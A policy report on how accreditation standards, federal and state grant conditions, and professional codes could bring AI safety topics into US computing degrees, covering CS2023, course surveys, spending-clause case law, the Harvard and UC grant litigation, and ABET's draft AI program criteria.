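# Accreditation, Grant Conditions and Professional Codes as Ways to Bring AI Safety into US Computing Education

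## Who decides what computing students learn about AI safety

The United States has no national curriculum for computing degrees. Professors at each college decide what their students study, and several federal statutes bar federal officials from directing them. Outside bodies can still influence those decisions. Accreditors, who review colleges and degree programs, can make a topic a condition of their approval. Public agencies can attach conditions to their funding. Professional societies can add a duty to the codes of conduct that students read. All three methods have been used in other subjects, such as research ethics and cybersecurity, and each could bring AI safety into computing education. Computing education here covers degrees in computer science, software engineering, information systems, cybersecurity, data science and AI.

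### What counts as AI safety

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk of human extinction. It became a technical research program with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which identified five problems. A system may do damage that its instructions don't mention, or get a high score without doing the intended task. It may act faster than people can check, or have to learn by trial and error where some errors are too harmful to risk. It may also face conditions unlike those it was trained on.

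For undergraduates, AI safety covers four fairly concrete topics. Testing for dangerous behavior means trying, before release, to make a system do something harmful. Students can learn to write such a test, run it enough times to estimate a failure rate, and state what it could have missed. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unfamiliar or when someone has tampered with them. Autonomous agents are AI systems that take a series of actions on their own, such as running code or sending email. Overseeing them means deciding which permissions to give them, what to log, which actions need a person's approval, and how to stop them. Incident reporting means recording failures and telling the people who can fix them or warn others.

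Responsible AI, a common label in curricula and policy, is broader than AI safety. It covers fairness, privacy, transparency and lawful use along with some safety topics. A company might use one model to screen job applicants and an agent to run its email. Someone working on responsible AI would ask whether the screening model rejects women more often than equally qualified men, and whether applicants can find out why. Someone working on safety would ask whether the agent might delete the email archive while tidying up, and whether anyone would notice in time.

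The two fields overlap, and a privacy leak belongs to both. But a college can meet a requirement to teach "responsible AI" with lectures on biased data and privacy law and never mention agents. AI educators' requests suggest this could happen. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports on roundtables that the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories, held with 202 experts on AI education. When the experts discussed ethics, they wanted courses to weave in fairness, accountability, transparency, bias, privacy and societal impact, and some added the energy that large models consume, but the list included none of the four safety topics.

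### How a computing degree gets its content

Faculty members propose courses, and committees of other faculty members approve them. A new course can start quickly. A new degree takes one to two years to get through a university's governance, according to Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* They suspect this is why so many departments have instead added an AI concentration to an existing degree.

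The main outside reference for faculty is *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, or CS2023, which Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024) wrote for three professional societies: the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The societies revise these guidelines about once a decade and cannot compel anyone to follow them. Eaton and Epstein (2024), who helped to write the guidelines, say in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* that successive editions have heavily influenced degree requirements worldwide. But Muzny and colleagues could find no documentation of any university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. Both can be true if departments adopt only the parts they want, which seems the most likely explanation.

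Unlike the professional societies, accreditors can withhold accreditation, which departments want. States have influence over public colleges, often through a board that must approve new degrees, and some legislators want states to have more. Bills introduced in New Jersey in early 2026 would have the state's Secretary of Higher Education develop model AI curricula for public colleges.

Employers have no formal role, but faculty listen to them. The CS2023 task force surveyed 865 industry practitioners and 110 academics about what a graduate should be like. Colleges are adding AI courses and minors partly because potential employers now ask new graduates in every field about their AI skills, Fortune (2026) reported in August. The chair of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin recently developed a course on AI essentials for students outside his department. This demand favors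 skill in using AI and gives professors much less reason to spend a week on incident reports.

### What CS2023 recommends

The task force divided computer science into 17 knowledge areas (KAs) and sorted the topics in each into tiers. Every graduate should cover the CS Core, which adds up to 270 classroom hours. Students who go deeper into an area should also cover its KA Core, and everything else is elective.

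Artificial intelligence gets 12 core hours, a little under a third of a standard 40-hour course. Eaton and Epstein count 16, because they include four hours that AI shares with algorithms and mathematics. The 2013 edition had no AI hours in its fully required tier. The area called Society, Ethics, and the Profession gets 18 hours across eleven units on subjects such as privacy, intellectual property and professional ethics.

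Here is where the four safety topics, or their nearest relatives, fall in CS2023.

| Safety topic | Required of every graduate | In deeper or elective tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous behavior | Measuring a model's performance on held-out data; understanding its shortcomings | Repeatable evaluation tests and independent validation of AI systems, under Security |
| Robustness | Overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely | Adversarial training, among the deep-learning topics |
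| Oversight of autonomous agents | Kinds of agents and degrees of autonomy; one item on human oversight and regulation | The whole unit on agents; human oversight of robots |
| Incident reporting | Nothing in the AI area | Monitoring and alerting, under software reliability |

The required column includes less about AI safety than it appears to. Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, so a good score on them shows little about how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions, and less about what it does when someone tries to misuse it. Human oversight shares a line with regulation and legal requirements, one of six lines in an overview of societal impact. That overview is one of three parts of a three-hour unit, so an instructor who divided the time evenly would spend ten minutes on oversight and regulation together. The unit's sample learning outcomes do include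 describing the failure modes of current generative models, and a good teacher could cover a lot under that outcome.

In the 2001 guidelines, the chapter on *Social, Ethical, and Professional Issues* included a unit with two core hours on the risks and liabilities of safety-critical systems, with historical examples of software risks. None of the eleven units in the chapter's 2023 successor is devoted to safety.

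The drafters kept the AI core small for practical reasons. Eaton and Epstein explain that the guidelines had to work for community colleges and small liberal arts programs as well as research universities, which limited the hours the drafters could require. Large language models came into wide use in the 18 months between the first draft and the final version, and the committee had to add them. The task force received only two formal reviews of the AI area across both drafts, though it also took informal comments. The committee tells faculty to keep the material current themselves until the next revision. Some of the experts in the roundtables that Cowit and colleagues ran thought a ten-year revision cycle was too slow for that to work, and one remarked that any AI curriculum you can find is probably already out of date.

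### How much students meet now

The best recent count of AI degrees comes from Muzny and colleagues, who collected program requirements from the websites of 569 four-year institutions in spring 2026. Those institutions produced 86% of US computer science graduates in 2023. In April 2026 they offered 118 AI concentrations, 89 AI minors and 73 AI majors, up from 62 majors at the end of January. Only 249 of the institutions had any AI program in their computing departments, though many of the other 320 offer electives in AI or machine learning.

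The team could read the full requirements for 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors. A general AI course is required in 92% of the majors. An AI ethics course is required in 37.9% of the majors and 24.1% of the minors. The researchers sorted courses under 13 labels, which included computer vision and "Responsible/Ethical AI" but not AI safety. Any required safety course would be counted under "Responsible/Ethical AI" or "Miscellaneous AI". The survey therefore gives a rough upper limit on required responsible AI courses and does not count safety courses separately.

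Most computing students are not AI majors. A 2024 survey that Cowit and colleagues describe invited 149 large departments, but only 56 replied. Of those, 60% did not require an AI course for their general computing degree, and 95% named a shortage of faculty able to teach AI as the main obstacle to offering more of it. Any new safety requirement would face the same shortage.

Ethics courses are the most likely place for safety material, and estimates of how common ethics requirements are vary with the method. In *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, Barkhuff and Zegura (2026) drew a random sample of US bachelor's programs, counted ethics teaching inside other courses as well as standalone courses, and found that 55% of programs require some. In *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'*, Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025) counted only standalone courses, and only at research-heavy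 or highly ranked universities. They found that 45.3% of the US public universities and 25.6% of the private ones required one. Among the US universities in the world top 200 for computer science, those that required the course ranked lower on average (120) than those that offered none (65).

It is harder to tell from a catalog what such courses teach. Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, mapped six AI-related courses in detail. All six covered harms, among them bias, privacy risks, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, but not all of them traced the harms to choices about data or design. The sample is very small, and the study is a work in progress. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a white paper by the National University of Singapore (NUS) and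 Google that followed two workshops at NUS, reports that standard undergraduate curricula typically leave out the evaluation and maintenance of software with AI components, even as an elective. This judgment is broader, but it rests on expert opinion rather than a count.

Individual instructors can go much further. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a redesigned introductory course in which students write about specification gaming (a system following its instructions literally while defeating their purpose), the limits of keeping a human in the loop, and whether designers are to blame when an agent perfectly pursues a bad objective. Whether students encounter these topics depends on who teaches the course.

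### Three levers

Accreditation is a periodic outside review that certifies that a college or degree program meets published standards. Institutional accreditors review whole colleges, and their approval gives colleges access to federal student aid, so few can do without it. Programmatic accreditors review individual degree programs. In computing, the programmatic accreditor is ABET, a private nonprofit whose standards include added criteria for degrees with AI in their name. Computing departments can choose not to seek ABET's approval, in which case its standards do not apply to them.

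A grant condition is something a recipient must do or accept to receive or keep public money. Congress can set such conditions under its constitutional power to spend. One condition many science students know is that people paid by certain federal grants must be trained in the responsible conduct of research. An undergraduate who never works on such a grant may never encounter this requirement.

A code of ethics is a professional society's published statement of its members' duties. CS2023 says graduates should know one, such as ACM's, and show a commitment to following it. ACM's *SEP CS Core*, a draft list of required topics, also includes these codes. If a society added a duty to test AI systems for dangerous behavior, some students would learn about it without anyone rewriting a curriculum. But most programmers need no license to work, which limits what a society can do about a member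 who ignores its code.

### From a written requirement to changed practice

Four steps lie between the wording of a requirement and any reduction in harm, and a requirement can stall at each of them. In computer security, for example, the accreditation criteria for computing programs gained an explicit security requirement in 2017, which took effect in 2019 (Schilling, 2025, *The State of the Practice Integrating Security in ABET Accredited Computer Science*).

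1. Someone writes the requirement down. Anyone can confirm this by reading the criteria.
2. Courses change. Accredited programs have had to demonstrate since 2019 that they cover security, but a department that already taught it had only to do the paperwork, and another could relabel an old networking lecture. The evidence to look for is a lab, an exam or a course that did not exist before.
3. Graduates know or do something different. A researcher could hand final-year students a program that lets an attacker slip commands into a web form, and compare how many spot the flaw before and after the rule, or inside and outside accredited programs.
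4. Working practice changes. Here the evidence would be fewer such flaws in the software that graduates and their employers release. This is the hardest step to show, because programming tools, company policies and laws change over the same years.

CS2023 completes part of the first step for AI safety by including a line on human oversight in the required core. The evidence on the later steps is about ethics teaching in general and is not encouraging. Alumni of computing programs said at roundtables run by Cowit and colleagues that the single credit or elective they had taken in ethics left them underprepared for ethical questions at work. In the courses that Zare and colleagues mapped, instructors seldom explicitly assessed the professional skills students would need on the job, so it was unclear whether students had learned them.

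Weichert and colleagues cite a more pointed objection from Raji and colleagues, who reviewed AI ethics syllabi and concluded that courses meant to improve the individual student's morality do not noticeably change how students do research or build applications, and that the practices of institutions matter more. Syllabi cannot settle that, because they do not show what graduates do in their jobs, but the worry is plausible. A new engineer who knows how to test an agent for dangerous behavior will do little testing at a company that allows no time for it before release.

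## What federal law allows a funder or agency to require

Federal officials have less legal power to impose course requirements than their budgets suggest. Several statutes stop them from using the Department of Education's programs to direct what colleges teach. Other agencies need authority from Congress for each condition they put on a grant, and the Constitution limits the conditions that Congress itself can attach to funding. Some AI safety requirements would satisfy all of these rules. Whether one does depends mostly on how far it reaches beyond the work the grant pays for.

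### The bans on federal control of curriculum

The broadest ban is section 1232a of Title 20 of the U.S. Code. It bars anyone from reading a provision of an "applicable program" as authorizing a federal agency or employee to direct, supervise or control a school's or college's curriculum, instruction, administration, staffing or choice of textbooks and library resources. Another section defines an applicable program as one that the Department of Education administers, which includes federal student aid and the department's own grants to colleges.

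Section 1232a governs how officials read other laws, so they cannot interpret a general phrase about improving higher education as a power to require a safety course. Congress can still impose a requirement in explicit terms, and it has done so on at least one subject. A provision that Senator Robert Byrd put into a 2004 spending act requires every educational institution that receives federal funds to hold a program on the US Constitution each September 17. A college can comply by holding a single lecture that no student has to attend.

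Section 3403(b), part of the 1979 act that created the Department of Education, repeats the ban for the Secretary of Education and the department's other officers, and extends it to control over accrediting agencies. It makes an exception for control "authorized by law", so Congress can permit such control. Without such a law, the Secretary cannot tell ABET to put AI safety into its computing criteria.

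Accreditors have a further protection in section 1099b. The Secretary recognizes the accreditors whose approval counts for federal student aid, and the statute requires them to have standards on several subjects, including curricula. In 2008 Congress barred the Secretary from issuing any regulation about those standards and from prescribing how accreditors judge student achievement. So the Secretary can check that an accreditor has a curriculum standard but cannot write AI safety into it. The department's 2026 accreditation rule must stay within that limit. Accreditors may add any standards they like.

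Section 7907 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibitions on Federal Government and use of Federal funds*, bars federal officials from using the main federal school-aid law to control the curriculum of a state, district or school. It also bars the department from spending that law's money to endorse a curriculum for elementary or secondary schools. These limits would matter to anyone who wanted AI safety in high school computing classes, but they do not affect college degrees.

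### Which research grants fall outside the bans

Most federal money for AI research at universities comes from agencies that these statutes do not mention. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) run their research programs under their own laws, so those programs are not "applicable programs." For example, according to Judge Allison Burroughs's *Memorandum and Order* (2025), Harvard held active grants from about a dozen federal agencies and departments in April 2025. Section 1232a covered only the grants from the Department of Education.

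Some NSF money is an exception. Section 3921, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition against the Federal control of education*, applies section 1232a to every program and award under the part of the Education for Economic Security Act of 1984 that authorized NSF programs in science and engineering education. Congress added the section in 1985, which it would have had no reason to do if section 1232a already covered the NSF. This is good evidence that the foundation's ordinary research grants are outside the ban. An NSF official who wanted to attach a teaching requirement to an education award would first have to check which law authorized the award.

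A funder can also avoid the bans by offering money for the work it wants done. When the NSF pays a department to design a course on testing AI agents, the course is the funded work, and the department applied to do it. Even the Department of Education can favor applicants who propose to work on a particular subject, and in 2025 it proposed such a priority for AI in education. Applicants who do not want to work on AI are less likely to win a grant with that priority, but they keep control of their curriculum.

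### What states can require

The federal bans do not bind states, which own and run public universities and have long set course content. Texas requires students at its public colleges to take six credit hours of American history and six of government. A Texas law that added three hours of AI safety for computing majors would be a familiar kind of law, though those hours would have to compete with other courses for space in the degree.

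The disputes have come from laws that restrict what professors may say. Florida's Individual Freedom Act of 2022, which its supporters called the Stop WOKE Act, barred instruction that promoted any of eight ideas about race and sex. The state argued that a professor at a public university speaks for the state in class, so the state can choose the message. Judge Mark Walker disagreed and blocked the university provisions that November. In August 2025, Judge David Proctor took a view closer to Florida's and refused to block a similar law in Alabama, giving weight to a public university's authority over its own courses.

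In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. The Court left open, and has not since decided, whether that rule applies to scholarship and teaching. Burroughs quotes that reservation in the Harvard case. Since *Garcetti*, several federal appeals courts have held that the rule does not apply to scholarship and teaching.

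A state law that requires a topic is easier to defend legally than one that forbids an opinion. A professor assigned to teach a unit on agent permissions can still tell students that the risks seem exaggerated. If the state required the professor to teach that advanced AI threatens human survival, without presenting any doubts, the case would look much more like Florida's. States have less power over private universities, which they license but do not run and which have their own First Amendment rights.

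### Why an agency needs authority from Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, so a condition that Congress could lawfully impose may be unlawful when an agency adds it on its own.

Federal courts have disagreed about how much authority general wording in a statute gives an agency to add its own grant conditions. In 2017 the Justice Department told cities and states that they would get police grants from the Byrne JAG program only if they let immigration agents into their jails and told the agents when certain prisoners would be released. Congress had written a formula for dividing the money, based on population and crime, and had mentioned neither condition. Federal appeals courts in Boston, Philadelphia, Chicago and San Francisco ruled that the department had no authority to add them. The appeals court in New York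 upheld the conditions because the statute gave the attorney general some power over the form and content of applications.

Research agencies have more room to set conditions than the Justice Department had under that formula. The NSF chooses among competing proposals, and its founding act gives it broad power to decide how to support research and on what terms. Yet when Congress wanted NSF grantees to train students in the responsible conduct of research, it wrote the requirement into a 2007 law rather than rely on that general power. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so an agency that relies on general wording for a new condition takes a larger legal risk than it would have ten years ago.

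### The Supreme Court's tests for conditions

Congress's own conditions have to satisfy several tests, most of which come from disputes with states.

In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities relied on a federal funding law that listed their rights, including treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Court compared a grant to a contract. A state can agree only to terms it knows about, so Congress must state any condition unambiguously. The Court read the list of rights as a statement of hopes, so Pennsylvania did not have to pay for it. Under this rule, a grant that asked a university to "promote responsible AI" would probably not require it to teach anyone about incident reporting.

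*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) brought together the tests for conditions on federal grants to states. Congress had told states to raise the drinking age to 21 or lose 5% of certain highway money, and South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer. The Court upheld the law. It said that spending must serve the general welfare, a question on which judges defer heavily to Congress. Conditions must be clear, relate to the federal interest in the program, and not require anything the Constitution forbids. The financial pressure on the state must also not amount to compulsion.

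Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented over relatedness. She thought Congress could tell a state how to build its highways but could not use highway money to regulate who drinks beer. The majority found the connection sufficient because safe travel was a purpose of the highway program and drunk young drivers threatened it. Since *Dole* the Court has never struck down a condition because it was unrelated, so in practice the relatedness test is weak. O'Connor's version would be a serious obstacle to most requirements about teaching.

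The Supreme Court first used the compulsion test to reject a federal condition in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion could have lost its existing Medicaid money too. Seven justices found this coercive. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget, while the average state stood to lose over 10%. He also objected that Congress, which may set terms for new money, was threatening an old and separate grant to make states accept a new program.

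Many law schools had kept military recruiters away from their campus job fairs because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, which cut off a whole university's funding from several federal departments if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment without dissent in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (FAIR, 2006). It reasoned that Congress could have ordered universities to admit recruiters directly, under its power to raise armies, so it could also make admission a condition of funding. The Court also found that the law regulated schools' conduct and left them free to criticize the military.

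In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (AOSI, 2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups taking federal money to fight HIV abroad adopt "a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking". Some of the groups worked with sex workers and feared losing their trust. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded program. The government may refuse to fund a message, but it may not make a grantee profess a belief as its own outside that program.

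Roberts admitted that the line is hard to draw, because Congress can always describe its program broadly enough that the condition seems to be part of it. The Court refused to let such a redefinition settle a case. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought the government could reasonably choose partners who shared its aims.

These tests protect some recipients more than others. The rule on clear notice protects any recipient. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Court applied the contract comparison behind this rule to a private physical therapy business. The compulsion test rests on the independence of states, so a state can use it, and perhaps its public university can too, but a private university cannot. It is unclear how far the relatedness test protects private recipients, because the leading cases concerned states.

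The First Amendment protects private universities more clearly than public ones. A private university can rely on AOSI directly. Courts have not settled whether a public university has First Amendment rights against the federal government, because it is part of a government, but its professors have individual rights and can sue.

### The university funding cases of 2025 and 2026

The most relevant rulings since AOSI concern the Trump administration's cuts to university research funding and its demands about teaching.

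On April 11, 2025, three federal agencies sent Harvard a letter setting conditions for keeping its federal funding. The university had to commission an outside audit of the views of students and staff, hire and admit enough people to balance those views, reduce the power of some faculty members, and close all programs on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The government would judge compliance until at least the end of 2028. Harvard refused on April 14, and within hours a federal task force froze $2.2 billion in grants. Most of the money was from the Department of Health and Human Services, which paused payments on 658 grants. The NSF ended six awards worth about $3.3 million. In another letter on May 5, the government told Harvard it would receive no new grants.

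Burroughs ruled for Harvard that September, treating the freeze as retaliation. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it did something the First Amendment protects, that it was harmed, and that the protected act was a substantial reason for the harm. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. Burroughs held that the First Amendment protected Harvard's refusal of the letter's terms, because they would have given the government a say in who may teach and what they may teach. She inferred the government's motive from the timing and wording of the freeze.

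The government made three main arguments. First, it said Harvard was a contractor with reduced speech rights, like a public employee. Burroughs found no binding authority for treating a private research university that way, and added that Harvard would win even if she did treat it that way. Second, the government said its letter was an offer, so a refusal merely ended a negotiation. Burroughs thought this disingenuous, since the letter invited no further discussion. Third, the government said it had acted against antisemitism. Burroughs counted ten terms in the letter, of which one related to antisemitism and six to matters such as who leads, who teaches and what they teach. Harvard had offered to keep talking about antisemitism.

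She also ruled on statutory grounds. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars race discrimination by recipients of federal money, lets agencies cut off funds only after steps that include a hearing and a report to Congress, and the agencies had taken neither step. In a companion suit by professors, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order and Final Judgment* (2025) declared that the termination letters violated Title VI. The *Judgment* (2025) in Harvard's own case permanently barred the agencies from withholding money in retaliation for protected speech, or on grounds of discrimination without following Title VI.

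The government has appealed, and a three-judge panel of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on October 5, 2026. The Associated Press put the sum at stake at over $2.6 billion (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*).

By then the government was mainly arguing about which court should decide the case. The Tucker Act sends contract claims against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant. *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings* (Moody, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer accepted that ordinary federal courts can hear Harvard's First Amendment claims, but said that an order to restore the grants enforces a contract. Harvard's lawyer replied that the speech and civil rights claims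 cannot be separated from the terminations, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The judges seemed skeptical of the government, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*. No decision had been reported by the start of December.

A lawsuit by University of California researchers is further along. In April 2025 the NSF and two other agencies ended the researchers' grants with form letters. Six researchers sued for themselves and their colleagues, which avoided the question of whether a public university has speech rights. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit divided the researchers into two groups. One group complained only that the letters gave no real reason. Following an August 2025 Supreme Court order about NIH grants, the court held that this was essentially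 a contract claim and probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

Others who had lost grants because officials connected their work with DEI or environmental justice kept the order restoring their grants. The agencies had chosen which of these grants to end regardless of program, based on the viewpoint the recipients seemed to express, which probably violates the First Amendment. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an agency may consider the viewpoints that academic research furthers. The Court declined on November 16, 2026 (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, 2026), with no noted dissent (The Dispute Index, *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts*, 2026).

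A court that declines to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's ruling. *Thakur* binds courts only in the western states of the Ninth Circuit, and it concerns a preliminary order. But it gives a researcher there a good argument against an agency that ends a grant because of the views behind the work. It doesn't give researchers an argument against an agency that sets up a new AI safety program and funds only safety research, because choosing a subject is an ordinary part of running a grant program.

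Universities sometimes accept funding conditions without waiting for a court to rule on them. Columbia lost $400 million in grants and contracts in March 2025, and within weeks it agreed to have a senior administrator review its regional studies programs, starting with the Middle East. In July it agreed to pay over $200 million to settle with the government and recover most of its grants. No court ruled on whether the government could lawfully ask for the review. A university that depends heavily on research money may accept a condition that it would have defeated in court two years later, which gives agencies more influence in practice than the case law allows.

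### One requirement in three versions

Suppose that the NSF gives a university's computing department $2 million for research on AI agents, and that the foundation wants more people to know how to test and supervise such systems. It could require the following, in order of reach:

- Everyone whom the grant pays takes eight hours of AI safety training.
- The department makes a safety unit compulsory in every one of its majors.
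- The university loses all federal research money, from every agency, unless all its computing degrees include safety.

| Test | Training for people on the grant | Safety in every major of the department | All research money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum bans | Do not cover an ordinary NSF research grant | Do not cover the NSF grant; would stop the Education Department | Would stop the Education Department; would not stop an explicit act of Congress |
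| Authority from Congress | Probably enough already | Probably missing | Missing; needs a new act |
| Clear notice | Satisfied if the call for proposals describes the training | Satisfied if the terms define the unit | Satisfied only for future grants |
| General welfare | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Relatedness | Strong | Arguable | Weak for most grants |
| Compulsion (states) | None | None | Possible |
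| First Amendment | Satisfied, if trainees need not profess a belief | Probably violated | Probably violated |

The training for people on the grant is close to what the NSF already requires in research ethics. The foundation would be setting terms for work it pays for, as it does with its rules on handling data and protecting human subjects. The training is clearly related to that work, and a department that dislikes the terms can turn down the one grant. Requiring people to learn how to limit an agent's permissions is fine, but requiring them to sign a statement that AI development should slow down would resemble the policy in AOSI. If the money came from an award under the 1984 education act, section 3921 would apply the curriculum ban. Training for paid staff might still be allowed, since the ban concerns the instruction a college offers its students, but that reading is open to dispute.

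The version that covers every major is the first to raise legal problems. Most of the students it affects receive nothing from the grant, and neither do most of the professors who would teach them. The NSF's general power to set terms for research does not obviously let it set degree requirements, and a judge who reads the statute without deferring to the agency would probably want more specific authorization from Congress.

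If Congress supplied it, *Dole* would be a fair precedent on relatedness, because a department that trains the next agent developers has some connection to a program on agents. A $2 million grant would also be too small to compel anyone. *AOSI* would be a greater obstacle, because the content of a major is speech, and the condition would control that speech in courses the grant does not fund. The NSF might reply that its real program was safer computing departments and therefore included the majors, but Roberts warned about this kind of redefinition.

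A defender of the condition would have two better arguments. First, a safety unit covers a subject without enforcing an opinion, unlike the demands made of Harvard or the pledge in AOSI, and professors could teach it skeptically. Second, the Constitution program that colleges must hold each September is also compulsory content tied to federal money, and no court appears to have struck it down. Both arguments have some force, but the September program requires only one event and doesn't affect any degree, while a required unit would take up part of a major. Burroughs's account of academic freedom also includes control over what the college teaches, whatever the viewpoint. Her ruling, however, is a trial court's, is under appeal, and concerns much more intrusive demands. A narrowly drawn safety unit would be a closer case than Harvard's, and I would not expect the lower courts to agree about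 it.

No agency acting alone can make all of a university's research money depend on whether it teaches AI safety. The NSF controls its own grants but not a cancer study that the NIH funds. A president could try to order the agencies to act together, but an order cannot give them authority that Congress withheld, and it might also be unconstitutional. In *NPR v. Trump* (2026), an executive order had told every agency to stop funding two public broadcasters, whatever the program or the quality of their applications, because the president disliked their news coverage. A federal judge held that the First Amendment does not allow this. A university that left safety out of its degrees would not be in quite the same position, since the government would be objecting to a gap in the curriculum and not to an opinion, but it would still be losing unrelated grants because of what it teaches.

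Congress has the authority that the agencies lack. Under a 1989 law, a college can receive no federal funds unless it has a program to prevent drug and alcohol abuse among its students and employees. That program, however, is outside the academic curriculum. If Congress set a similar condition for computing degrees, it would have to apply it to future grants, because universities accepted their current ones on other terms. Congress would also have to explain how the content of a software engineering major relates to a grant in another field, such as one for studying coral reefs.

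State universities could also argue, as states successfully did against the Medicaid expansion, that Congress would be threatening old and separate grants to obtain something new. The outcome is uncertain because federal research money at a state's universities is usually a much smaller share of the state's budget than Medicaid, and closer to what South Dakota stood to lose in *Dole*.

A private university would have to challenge the funding condition under the First Amendment. The government's best reply would be FAIR, where the Court let Congress withhold federal funds from a whole university because of its law school's conduct. But that decision depended on the Solomon Amendment regulating military recruiters' access to campus, and on Congress's power to require that access directly. A law ordering private universities to teach a particular subject would regulate speech, so Congress could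 not defend the condition by arguing that it could impose the requirement directly.

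## How an accreditation standard becomes course content at ABET

ABET is a private organization, so the limits on federal power over teaching do not apply to it. It could add AI safety to its standards for computing degrees once the societies and committees behind those standards agreed. A new standard takes two years or more to reach its first campus visit, and professors then largely decide how to apply it in their classrooms.

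### How ABET writes its criteria

ABET is a federation of more than two dozen professional and technical societies. Its Computing Accreditation Commission (CAC) reviews computing degrees. CSAB, whose members include the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, is the lead society for those degrees.

Every degree the CAC accredits must meet its general criteria. Program criteria add requirements for degrees with certain words in their titles, such as "cybersecurity" or "data science". A degree whose title names two such subjects must meet the program criteria for both.

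ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* (2026) and CSAB (2024) describe how new program criteria come into force:

1. CSAB drafts the text. It consults departments that the criteria would affect, and other societies with an interest in the subject.
2. The CAC's criteria committee accepts the draft, accepts part of it or sends it back. The commission then votes, usually at its July meeting.
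3. The Computing Area Delegation, the group of ABET delegates with the final say on computing criteria, decides in the fall whether to release the draft for public comment. The comment period must last at least 180 days. CSAB calls it a year, because the Delegation does not vote again until the next fall.
4. CSAB and the CAC read the comments, revise the text and approve it again.
5. The Delegation takes a final vote, and the CAC applies the criteria to reviews that begin the following fall.

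The CAC's own committee drafts the general criteria. Some of these are identical across ABET's four commissions, and changing those requires the approval of the whole Board of Delegates. The curriculum criterion is not shared in this way, so the computing side can change it without the engineering side's approval.

Outsiders have the most influence during the comment period. ABET can make substantive changes in response to comments without opening another round, so a phrase someone suggests in the spring can be in the final text by the fall.

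### The criteria for AI degrees

In October 2024, ABET made CSAB the lead society for degrees in AI and machine learning, CSAB reported. The Delegation released a first draft of program criteria for these degrees on October 24, 2025, according to ABET's *Proposed Changes*. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) contains the draft and set a deadline of June 15, 2026, for comments. In July, the CAC approved a revised version, which appears in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes*.

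| Part of the criteria | October 2025 draft | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What graduates can do with AI-based solutions | "Design and implement" them | "Design, implement, and evaluate" them |
| Required coursework | 42 credit hours in AI | 42 credit hours in AI and computing |
| Infrastructure topic | "AI system architecture and infrastructure" | Adds "AI/MLOps, and workflows" |
| Ethics topic | "Ethics and responsible AI" | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" |
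| Major project | Required | Left to the general criteria, which now require one |
| Mathematics | Nine credit hours, including data visualization | Nine credit hours, without data visualization |

The 42 credit hours are about fourteen courses, or roughly a third of a bachelor's degree. They must cover seven fundamental topics, advanced topics, and at least one area in which people apply AI. Two of the fundamental topics are in the table. The other five are AI foundations such as search and reasoning, programming and algorithms, data engineering, machine learning, and the design of AI solutions.

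None of the seven mentions safety. "Secure" AI clearly includes defending a system against someone who corrupts its training data or hides instructions in an email that an agent will read. It does not obviously include preventing an agent from doing damage by mistake, since that involves no attacker. A professor could easily teach incident reporting as part of MLOps, the practice of deploying, monitoring and updating models in use, but the text does not require it.

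The word "evaluate" is the most promising addition, because it describes something graduates must be able to do. But a student can evaluate a model by measuring its accuracy on held-out data without ever looking for dangerous behavior.

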